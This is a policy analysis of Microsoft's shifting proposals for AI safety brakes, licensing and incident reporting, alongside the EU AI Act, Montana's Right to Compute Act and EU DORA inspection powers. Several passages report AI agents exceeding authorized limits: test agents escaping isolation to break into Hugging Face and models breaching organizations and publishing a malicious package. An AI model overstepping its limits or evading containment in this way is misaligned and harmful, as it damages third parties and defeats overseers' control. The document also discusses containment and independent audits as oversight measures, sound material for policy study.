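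This was a fair answer about the models of 2023, but it does not show that the brakes would work. The center's tests of what those models could do are weak evidence about their more capable successors, which most need a reliable brake. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly exceeded the limits their developers had authorized, so the old results are no longer very reassuring. Designers can no longer assume that a model will be too weak to try to defeat a shutdown, although exceeding a limit is not the same thing.

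The second brake is a better safeguard than the tests because a data center operator can stop its servers without the model's cooperation, however capable the model is. Stopping them protects people only if the model runs nowhere else and the staff realize in time that they need to do it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has come closest to making something like a safety brake compulsory. Its AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant to serve as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and to stop it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The "safe state" requirement addresses the problem of the island's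 grid, because a halt that causes a blackout would hardly count as safe.

The Act binds both the companies that provide high-risk systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and the organizations that use them. Providers must design the means of control, and users must assign competent people to oversee the system. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, The National Law Review reports.

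It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act's rules for safety components will cover an AI that balances a power grid. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. During the negotiations, EU member states distinguished such components from the system that manages the infrastructure. Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* gives the example of a dam, where the mechanism that opens the gates belongs to the management system, while the technology that monitors water pressure is a safety component.

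On that reading, the Act's stop button would be compulsory for an AI that watches for overloaded power lines but perhaps not for one that runs the power stations. Microsoft's priorities were almost the opposite, since it wanted brakes on the AI that controls operations. The Act can be read more broadly, because its general definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

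The Act treats data centers mainly as infrastructure that needs protection. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center, which is high-risk because of its direct safety function. If Microsoft used such a system in its European data centers, it would have to follow the rules for users. But it would not need a license to host another company's grid controller, and the critical infrastructure rules do not require a data center operator to have a second brake for its customers' AI. A host could still have duties if it also provides the AI system.

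### The Homeland Security framework

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. It developed the framework with an advisory board that included Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The framework gives voluntary recommendations to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society groups.

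The framework covers data centers, encouraging cloud providers to control access to their systems, protect their buildings, watch for anomalous activity and set up clear ways to report it. Microsoft had proposed similar security conditions for its data center license, but the framework doesn't require providers to get government permission or penalize them for ignoring its advice. A power company that wants the data center to provide a second safety brake would have to negotiate for it in their contract.

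### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana nearly required a safety brake in 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". For the grid on the island, that would have meant less than six minutes. The bill also covered what the Blueprint had left out. Before a full shutdown, the organization using the AI would have had to consider the possible disruption. It would also have needed a backup and a plan for running the facility without AI, and would have had to test and review them every year.

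MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still lists it under a title about "requiring shutdowns". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the organization using the AI write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organization may write the policy after putting the AI into service, and the act sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

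The duty is binding, but the act sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check the policies. It also applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court borrowed that meaning, a system that controls pumps or power lines might fall outside the act, which the legislature surely did not intend.

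Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) includes power stations, water treatment plants and dams in its list of critical infrastructure facilities but not data centers, so the duty to write a policy does not cover data centers as such. The act's main purpose is to protect the use of computing from state regulation. Any state or local measure that restricts the lawful private use of computers, including a permit, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana would have to meet that test to require a data center license like the one Microsoft proposed. The test would not apply to a federal license, because the act covers only state and local government.

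The amendments also weakened the case for a later shutdown rule. Zolnikov's original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and restore human control as a compelling government interest. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that facilities develop a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still argue for a shutdown rule, but without support from the statute.

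### Nadella's emergency brake

On October 10, 2026, Nadella returned to the idea of a brake in a post on X, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) He wanted an authorized person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, which he compared to an emergency brake, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. His advice was for any company that gives an advanced model sensitive data or lets it take important actions, while the Blueprint's safety brakes were only for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

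In 2023 Microsoft wanted people to intervene once a system showed unintended behavior. Nadella was more pessimistic, writing that "we must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." He compared models to employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that companies already limit what such employees can do and log their activity. Nadella wanted companies to treat models the same way.

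A grid company on the island that followed this advice would limit the AI before anything went wrong. For example, a separate program might reject any order that changed a power station's output by more than 20 megawatts a minute. Wrong orders would then do less damage before anyone noticed them, and the engineer would have more time to hand over control.

Nadella also wanted the controls to be outside the model, and the model to be unable to change its own permissions. The Blueprint called for the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which could leave part of the safety work to the component that is failing. Its second brake, at the data center, was already an outside control, and Nadella extended that principle to everything a model can reach or do. This addresses the worry about capable systems better than the 2023 tests did, because it works without assuming that the model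 is weak. It still depends on the outside controls holding, and Nadella acknowledged that more advanced models would need more advanced containment.

Two of his other principles help with problems that the Blueprint left open. No important outcome should depend on a single model, which is an argument for giving a power grid a backup controller. Companies should test their systems against failures and attacks as well as in routine use. But his emergency brake has the elevator's weakness. If an AI is moving a neighborhood from one power line to another and someone stops it after it has disconnected the first, the neighborhood loses power. A person can safely stop a model mid-task only if the rest of the system can finish or undo the task.

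Nadella called for audits that are independent of the model. Business Today describes the principle as keeping the system under evaluation from controlling the evidence about its own behavior. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, so that an auditor does not have to rely on the model's account of what it did. This is more rigorous than the operators' own tests in the Blueprint, but a company could apparently meet the principle with its own auditors, as long as they did not rely on that account.

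Nadella's advice fits Microsoft's business. The company sells software that checks identities, limits access and records activity, and it hosts models from several developers. A customer that trusts no single model has more reason to buy these controls and to use several models through one cloud. The advice may still be sound, and a grid company could follow it with another supplier's products.

Nadella's post asks companies to act and proposes no license. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*, the post "does not announce a Microsoft product, a company policy or a regulatory proposal" and does not specify who would write or enforce the containment standards Nadella wanted. Microsoft has not necessarily withdrawn its 2023 proposal, since advice to businesses need not repeat a request to legislators. But Nadella let each company make decisions that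 the Blueprint gave to government, such as which systems need a brake and whether the tests are good enough.

He also wanted companies to tell the people affected when a system fails or is compromised, and to share the lessons with the industry. Under the Blueprint, license holders would have reported important developments to a regulator. The day before Nadella's post, Trump's new AI task force had warned developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

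## What Microsoft asked governments for after 2023

Nadella asked nothing of governments in his post, but within days Brad Smith called for new laws on AI. By then Microsoft had twice changed what it was asking for. In 2025 Smith warned senators against requiring companies to get approval before they release AI, as a license for models would. In 2026 he again wanted binding rules, with government evaluators examining new models before release. He does not appear to have renewed the request for a data center license.

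### Early statements

A month after Microsoft published the Blueprint, Smith told Euronews, in *AI not existential risk to mankind, but needs human control* (2023), that he fully expected a voluntary code on AI to become mandatory. The EU and the United States had just announced plans for such a code. He thought a mandatory code would be good if governments got the content right first, and he advised them to begin with the eight or ten things that mattered most.

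In February 2024, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Spanish newspaper El País that AI should have at least as much safety regulation as a carton of milk, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* (2024). He was still using the comparison more than two years later. In the same interview, he again asked for an emergency brake, like those on buses and trains, but warned against "onerous administration" that would drive up costs. He said Microsoft could afford it, while start-ups might suffer. Critics had made much the same point about Microsoft's own licensing proposal.

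American dairies need permits, which officials can suspend, and officials inspect farms and processing plants. An AI law based on Smith's milk comparison would therefore include both licensing and inspections. In 2024, however, Smith spoke only of a "safety floor", which legislators could also set through product standards that companies meet without first getting permission.

### The January 2025 essay

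In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), Smith asked the incoming Trump administration for more federal money for basic research, a national plan to teach people AI skills, and help exporting American AI before China could establish its own products abroad. He warned against slowing the American private sector with "heavy-handed regulations."

The only rule Smith asked for in the essay was an export control policy that would protect chips in "trusted datacenters" while letting American companies expand quickly. He did not propose licenses for models or data centers, customer checks or a new regulator. He discussed data centers mainly as investments and exports. Microsoft planned to spend more than $35 billion on them in 14 countries within three years, and Smith wrote that American companies' data centers met the US government's highest standards for cybersecurity and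 physical security.

The omission of licensing is weak evidence that Microsoft had abandoned the idea, because Smith's essay was about economic growth and didn't need to list every law he supported. Smith also praised regulatory cooperation among democracies and hoped Trump would build on it. But he passed up an obvious opportunity to ask a new government for a licensing agency.

### Voluntary standards

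In February 2025 Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, an internal policy that followed from a voluntary commitment it had made with other AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Microsoft commits to checking its most capable models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

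These steps resemble the duties Microsoft had proposed for licensed developers in 2023, except that under the framework Microsoft judges whether its own model passes, and no regulator can overrule it.

Microsoft took a similar position when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan. It asked the government to use existing cybersecurity standards instead of writing duplicate policies, and to invest in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes several of those standards. Smith later summarized this part of the submission in written answers to the U.S. Senate, printed in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, the record of a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025.

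In the same answers, Smith told a senator that voluntary cybersecurity standards would be useful for large models and the infrastructure used to train them. He preferred flexible standards to "prescriptive cybersecurity requirements". Two years earlier, the Blueprint had proposed making security a duty of licensed data center operators, who would have risked their licenses if they failed to meet it.

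Customer checks had also become a matter of company policy. Smith described Microsoft's terms of use, its code of conduct for AI services, and a program that restricts access to services with a higher risk of misuse. He did not ask Congress to require other companies to do any of this, and he did not ask for a new regulator. He did support the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he suggested that NIST check whether companies' tests of their models are scientifically valid.

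Microsoft still wanted binding rules for data centers abroad. In *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony for the hearing, Smith (2025) repeated his February request to keep the security standards in the export rules and drop the caps on chips. A data center in Poland would then have had to meet US government security standards to get its chips, while one in Iowa could have followed voluntary standards. Smith had a practical reason to treat them differently, since the standards abroad were meant to keep chips from reaching China. But the 2023 license would have covered the Iowa data center too, and its purpose was to control what developers did with the models they trained there.

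### "Preapproval requirements"

When Smith discussed permits with the senators in May 2025, he mostly wanted them issued faster. He said Microsoft had 872 permit applications under way in more than 40 countries when he last checked. In the United States, state and local permits for a data center usually took six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. He also wanted the country to train half a million electricians over the next decade.

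Smith's clearest break with his 2023 position came when the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked the witnesses how harmful it would be for the United States to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, said it would be disastrous. Smith said he agreed, and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements".

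Smith's rejection of preapproval requirements is hard to reconcile with his statement to another Senate panel in September 2023 that Microsoft supported licensing, because a license is a preapproval requirement. Cruz's question had included the words "heavy handed" and comparisons to Europe and California's SB 1047, so Smith may have meant to reject only clumsy rules of that kind. But Smith left out "heavy handed" when he restated the point, and he made no exception for the few most capable models. He also said "including at state levels", which means he had federal requirements in mind as well.

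Nobody in the room was likely to press Smith on his change of position. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he did not think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval either. Lima-Strong (2025), in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, saw "a notable shift in posture" for some of the industry's leaders and gave Altman as the example. Smith's shift was as large, since he had wanted to license data centers as well as models.

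### Emergency powers and escaped agents

By the summer of 2026 the US government was restricting AI models without having a licensing law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to give early access to its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had vetted. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system.

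Smith called this "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, an interview with Nolan (2026). He thought the government had been right to act against Fable 5 and that frontier models need assessment before release. But he complained that officials had used export controls because they had no other tool. He wanted them to have "enough of a touch" to do what was necessary without being heavy-handed.

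This was already a move away from his position in 2025, but a smaller one than it may seem, because Smith did not ask for a license and a government can assess a model without having the power to refuse it. He was also speaking as an exporter, and clear rules would help Microsoft reassure buyers abroad. European politicians had reacted to the withdrawal by calling for less dependence on American technology, and Nolan quotes Smith as saying that people abroad will not buy from American companies unless they can be confident of supply.

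The interview appeared on July 9. From July 11 to 13, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

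### The White House accord

President Trump responded to such incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. They were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for his AI company, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check that AI systems do what their developers intend and do not break into other systems.

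Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable. One critic told the BBC that it lets companies "define what counts as safety".

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord, according to SMARTmania's *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu*. TVN24's *Wiceprezes Microsoftu* reports that Smith said Microsoft would gladly sign, and that he called the accord a good and necessary step that was no longer sufficient. He reasoned that responsible companies would keep such promises, while the danger comes from companies that care less about responsibility. The same argument could also apply to the voluntary standards he favored in 2025.

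### What Smith asked for in October 2026

Smith made his new requests in interviews with ITV News and the BBC, which published its interview on October 12. He told the BBC that AI has to meet fewer safety rules than a washing machine, and that every carton of milk is subject to "safety rules and inspection". He had used the comparison in 2024 without mentioning inspection, at least in the passage Windows Central quotes. This time he mentioned it only briefly, and he did not propose that officials inspect data centers.

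His first request was for emergency brakes on AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. SMARTmania reports that he wanted both the companies that run the models and the cloud providers that host them to have a brake. The Blueprint had also proposed these two brakes, but it wanted the data center to be licensed. He also told ITV that governments should be able to switch systems off, much as they ground aircraft. The Blueprint had left that decision to companies, although a regulator with the power to withdraw a license could have achieved the same thing more slowly.

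A brake would have been of limited use against the malicious package that Anthropic's model published. Shutting down the model's servers does not remove software already running on other people's computers, and the owners can't delete it until they know about it. Smith's second request would address this by legally requiring companies to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaches their systems, according to Capital FM's *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president*. Many countries already require companies to notify people after a data breach.

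A developer can meet such a duty only if it knows what its agents have done. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A reporting law would therefore need to require developers to monitor and record their agents' actions.

Smith said his most important request concerned independent evaluation, but reports of it differ. Capital FM reports that he suggested independent government evaluators should vet new AI technology, but also that he spoke of "deciding when" outside evaluators should sign off on a product before its release. SMARTmania describes the question as whether government evaluators should approve the most capable models.

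If the law only requires vetting, a developer can still release a model that did badly, as it could under the 2025 Senate bill. If the evaluators must sign off, they can refuse, so the developer needs what amounts to a license. This is the preapproval that Smith had warned against 17 months earlier. He seems to have accepted that governments should consider requiring a sign-off for the most powerful models, without committing himself to a particular rule.

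He also told ITV that a company should be legally liable if its AI causes catastrophic harm through misuse and the company was negligent in developing it.

### Why Britain?

Smith thought Britain was the country best placed to lead on these rules because of the technical skill of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He also thought the US government would accept standards from Britain more readily than from the European Union. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to promote common principles for AI.

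However, the institute only evaluates models and is not the regulator Microsoft had asked for in the Blueprint. It sees models before release only because developers agree to show them, as The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* explains. That arrangement proved fragile when Trump told American developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the institute. Anthropic then kept British officials from examining its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*, which adds that Trump has reportedly reversed the ban.

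Britain could make testing compulsory. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider regulating advanced models if the voluntary system proved insufficient. But a British law could directly control only what companies offer in Britain, and developers might release their models there later. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that OpenAI already released models later in the European Union because of the long process required before release. A British rule would apply worldwide only if other governments copied it, and most of the companies and many of the largest data centers are in the United States.

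### The requests compared

The table compares the Blueprint with Smith's essay, testimony and answers to the Senate in 2025 and with press accounts of his interviews in October 2026.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the most capable models | License | Warning against "preapproval requirements" | Government evaluators to vet models; possibly a sign-off |
| AI data centers | License | Voluntary security standards at home, binding ones abroad | No reported request for a license |
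| Customer checks | Legal duty for sensitive uses | Company policy at home; export rules abroad | No reported request |
| Government body | Preferably a new agency | Support for existing standards and testing bodies | Britain's AI Security Institute to lead on standards |
| Safety brakes | Legal duty for critical infrastructure | No request | Brakes for developers and cloud providers; government power to shut systems down |
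| Incidents | Reports to the regulator | No request | Legal duty to report and to tell victims |

### Explaining the changes

Politics explains the timing of these changes well. When Blumenthal and Hawley offered a licensing framework in 2023, Smith endorsed it. His January 2025 essay appeared on the first day of a new Congress and two weeks before Trump took office, as GeekWire noted. In it, he praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI several times. At the hearing in May, he agreed with a chairman who opposed prior approval. Smith's call for regulation in October 2026 fits less well, because it contradicted the president's preference for self-regulation. But he made it in London, recommended that Britain take the lead, and told ITV that Trump was right not to want to hold back innovation. By then members of both parties in Congress were drafting AI safety laws, so calling for regulation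 was less politically risky than it would have been a year earlier.

Microsoft's commercial position explains much of what it asked for. In 2025 the company needed electricity, building permits and export licenses, and Smith's testimony covered all three. In 2026 it needed to convince foreign customers that Washington would not suddenly cut off their AI services. But commercial interest can explain almost any position. Microsoft would have benefited from a license because it could afford to comply, yet it also benefited from not having one because it could build faster. Some of the October requests would also cost Microsoft money. It develops its own models and hosts other companies' models, and a liability law or a government power to order shutdowns could hurt both businesses.

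Executives at other AI companies faced similar suspicion when they called for slower development in 2026. The Straits Times lists motives people attributed to them, including preserving their companies' lead, forestalling tougher government action and slowing their own spending. Smith asked for rules, not a slowdown, but the first two motives could apply to him too.

New evidence of danger cannot explain why Microsoft dropped licensing in 2025. Models had become more capable since GPT-4, and Microsoft had argued in 2023 that greater capability was the reason to license them. New evidence does help explain Microsoft's requests in 2026. The Blueprint had nothing like the duty to notify victims, which closely matches what went wrong that summer. TVN24 reports that Smith cited agents escaping human control and models' threat to cybersecurity as reasons to start on new rules. But the agents' attack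 on Hugging Face did not change his mind about examining models before release, because he had already called for that in the July 9 interview. The earlier alarm over Fable 5 may have changed it.

Another possible explanation is that Smith held one view throughout and emphasized different parts of it. He asked for brakes in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and he always wanted regulation to be light enough not to slow innovation. In 2023 he expected voluntary rules to become mandatory once governments knew what worked, and his move from voluntary standards in 2025 to legal duties in 2026 fits that expectation. This explanation works for brakes and fairly well for data center security, but not for licensing, which he supported in 2023, warned against in 2025 and partly reopened in 2026.

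The public record therefore shows that Microsoft changed its view, and that evidence wasn't the only reason. It doesn't show whether politics or commerce mattered more to Smith, because both usually gave him reason to say the same things. In early 2025, for example, a new president hostile to regulation took office just as Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers and wanted no delays.

A bill would test Microsoft's support for regulation better than an interview. The senators negotiating over a power to block unsafe models could give that power to the US government, which might one day use it to delay a Microsoft model. If Microsoft supported such a bill, it would be accepting a real constraint at home, which Smith's praise for British evaluators did not require.

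## European financial supervisors' power to inspect Microsoft

Since late 2025, three European Union financial supervisors have had the legal power to enter Microsoft's data centers in the EU without the company's consent. The three agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets respectively. Their power comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which has applied since January 2025.

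EU legislators wrote DORA to stop computer failures from spreading through the financial system, and AI training was not their concern. But it is a rare case in which officials from outside the United States have a right to enter a hyperscaler's buildings. (The abolished US export program provided for on-site reviews abroad, but by American officials.)

### Why banks' use of the cloud led to inspections

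A bank that moves its payment system to Azure still answers to its supervisor when the system fails. Before the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the supervisor could examine the bank but had few tools for examining the cloud provider. The European Union has about 22,000 financial firms, and legislators feared that a cyber incident at one of them, or at a supplier they share, could spread to the rest. Banks could not easily check the suppliers themselves, because they had trouble negotiating audit rights and sometimes could not enforce those already in their contracts.

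Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent of them originated with outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Many of these providers are not cloud operators, and two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Still, the figures support the EU's view that supervising only the banks would miss a substantial part of the risk.

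### How the supervisors designated Microsoft

The ESAs oversee only providers that they have designated as critical to finance. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the ESAs used these to identify the providers that firms depend on, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the agency for securities markets. The ESAs then considered how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Each provider could contest the assessment before the final decision.

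The ESAs' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on November 18, names 19 critical third-party providers, including Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. A company can ask to be added to the list, but it can't simply decline designation.

Designation is not a license, because Microsoft does not need the ESAs' permission to open a data center in Dublin or sell cloud services to a German bank. However, financial firms may use a designated provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. This gives supervisors a company they can enforce penalties against in European courts. Microsoft already had an EU subsidiary, which the ESAs designated directly.

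### What officials can do inside the EU

One of the three agencies acts as Lead Overseer for each provider. It works with a team that includes staff from national supervisors, so the officials who enter a Microsoft building could come from several countries.

The overseer can begin with a simple request for information, which Microsoft may decline. If the overseer issues a formal decision instead, Microsoft must hand over the requested information, such as contracts, security audits and incident reports. In an investigation, the overseer can also examine and copy records, summon Microsoft's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic.

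During an on-site inspection, officials can enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They normally give reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced in an emergency or when a warning would defeat the purpose. The overseer has to assess the physical security of data centers, among other things, so it has reason to visit them. DORA lets officials check in person the kind of reports that a regulator would have received from licensed data centers under the Blueprint.

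If Microsoft refuses to cooperate, the overseer must impose a daily penalty after at least 30 days. The maximum is 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for up to six months. Microsoft's sales are roughly $1 billion a day, so if the overseer counted the whole group's turnover, the penalty could reach about $10 million a day, or $1.8 billion over six months. Microsoft might argue that only the turnover of the designated Irish company counts.

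These penalties apply when a provider withholds information, access or progress reports. After an inspection, the overseer issues recommendations, and Microsoft has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. The overseer cannot fine Microsoft for rejecting them, but it normally has to name the company publicly if the explanation is inadequate.

As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of a service. Losing Europe's banks would probably hurt Microsoft more than the penalty. But supervisors would find the order hard to use because banks depend so heavily on cloud companies, which is also why the EU regulated those companies. A bank may need many months to move its payment system, and supervisors must consider whether a suspension would endanger the bank's operations.

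### Inspections outside the EU

DORA lets providers serve European banks from anywhere in the world, so the equipment or staff that supervisors want to examine may be outside the EU. Article 36 gives supervisors much weaker powers there.

Suppose supervisors come to doubt how engineers at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle control access to systems used by a bank in Frankfurt (the case is invented). The overseer would first have to question Microsoft's Irish company and use its powers at sites in the EU. If that were not enough, it could ask to visit the headquarters, but only under four conditions:

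- the overseer considers the inspection necessary for its duties
- the inspection directly concerns services to financial firms in the EU
- Microsoft consents
- the relevant US authority has received official notice and has not objected

Either Microsoft or the US government could therefore stop the visit. If both allowed it, the officials could enter the building, examine and copy records, and interview people who agreed to talk. Unlike in Dublin, they could not seal rooms, summon Microsoft's representatives or demand records of telephone and data traffic.

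The American veto was hard to avoid, because officials of one state generally can't exercise their powers on another's territory without its permission. Microsoft has a veto for much the same reason, since European officials can't force the company to admit them unless an American law requires it to. States can solve this by treaty, as they have for inspections of chemical plants, but DORA is the EU's own law and cannot bind the United States.

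Refusing consent could still have consequences for Microsoft. The overseer would have to proceed with the documents it had, record what it had been unable to check, and take the gap into account in its recommendations. Banks must consider the risks identified in those recommendations when they manage their suppliers. The overseer can also demand records from a provider's EU subsidiary even if the provider stores them elsewhere, according to the ESAs and UK Financial Authorities' *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination*. Microsoft could therefore keep officials out of its headquarters but might still have to hand over the records. The officials would then have to rely on Microsoft's documents for what they had wanted to inspect in person.

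The ESAs signed this memorandum with Britain's financial regulators on January 14, 2026 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). It indicates how much cooperation the ESAs can expect from a friendly country. They must give the British regulators at least six weeks' notice of an inspection, or three if it is urgent. If the regulators don't answer within 15 business days, the ESAs may treat their silence as consent. But the memorandum is not legally binding, the British can refuse to cooperate on public interest grounds, and the provider must still agree to the visit.

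The procedure also works fully only for providers that Britain has designated under its own similar law. For any other provider, the ESAs would have to look for a different British authority to notify, and the memorandum allows that there may be none. Britain's Treasury had not published a list of designated companies by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

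The U.S. government's agreement might be harder to get. Trump banned sharing unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute. The ban has reportedly been reversed, but it suggests that his administration might object to European officials in an American data center even if Microsoft did not.

### Has anyone inspected Microsoft?

As of early December 2026, the ESAs do not appear to have announced an on-site inspection of Microsoft. When they published their list a year earlier, ESMA mentioned only "upcoming examination activities". The ESAs' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes a yearly risk assessment, an individual plan for each provider, and regular monitoring between examinations. It treats inspections as the most intrusive kind of examination, so the overseer may well have spent the first year mainly on meetings and requests for documents.

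The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no inspection took place. The overseer must normally publish any penalty it imposes, but it does not have to disclose inspections, and it sends its recommendations to the provider and the supervisors rather than to the public. An uneventful inspection of a Microsoft data center could therefore remain unknown for years.

Microsoft's acceptance of this oversight also reveals little about its attitude to inspectors, because Microsoft did not write the law and could escape it only by giving up most of its business with European banks and insurers. Amazon and Google accepted the same terms. Microsoft's acceptance does suggest that a hyperscaler can tolerate a legal right of inspection, at least before officials have used it much. A request under Article 36 would be a better test of Microsoft's willingness, because the company could refuse without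 incurring a penalty for the refusal itself. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly how it would answer such a request.

### Audits by Microsoft's customers

Banks also have inspection rights. If a bank uses a cloud service for a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The provider must cooperate with on-site visits and let the inspectors copy relevant documents.

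These rights can reach further than the ESAs' own power because the clause has no geographic limit. If a bank in Frankfurt runs a critical system in an American data center, its contract must let its auditor inspect the service there. The provider consents when it signs the contract, whereas under Article 36 it can wait to consent until the overseer asks. A private auditor also exercises no government power, so the host country has less reason to object.

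Microsoft accepted terms of this kind before DORA applied. Its standard contract amendment for financial customers sets out a process that can end with a regulator examining its premises. Because Microsoft drafted these terms itself, they are better evidence than its designation that it was willing to be inspected. However, it wanted banks' business, and European banking rules already expected banks to obtain audit rights.

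Customers' audits are likely to be less intrusive in practice than their contracts allow. A data center serves many customers, so an auditor for one bank could see another's information. DORA therefore lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" when an audit would affect other clients' rights, which could mean accepting an independent auditor's report instead of a visit. A small bank also has little leverage over Microsoft and few people qualified to inspect a data center.

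Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include reviewing banks' dependence on cloud providers and extending its inspections of how banks manage those providers. These are inspections of banks, and would not necessarily take officials into a Microsoft building.

### What DORA does not cover

None of these inspectors is responsible for finding out what AI models a company is training. The ESAs explain in their guide that the oversight does not cover problems with services for customers that are not regulated financial firms. OpenAI is not a bank, so a training run it carried out on Azure would be outside their remit, even in the same building as a bank's payment system. An official checking that building's locks and backup power might have no authority to ask what its GPUs were being used for.

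The supervisors have begun to consider advanced AI, mainly as a source of risk to banks. On July 31, 2026, the ESAs issued a statement on how financial firms should manage risks from frontier models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on model suppliers, though their customers will probably ask them harder questions about security. If Microsoft sells a bank access to a model as part of a cloud service, DORA can cover the reliability and security of that service, but it does not call for testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

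Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

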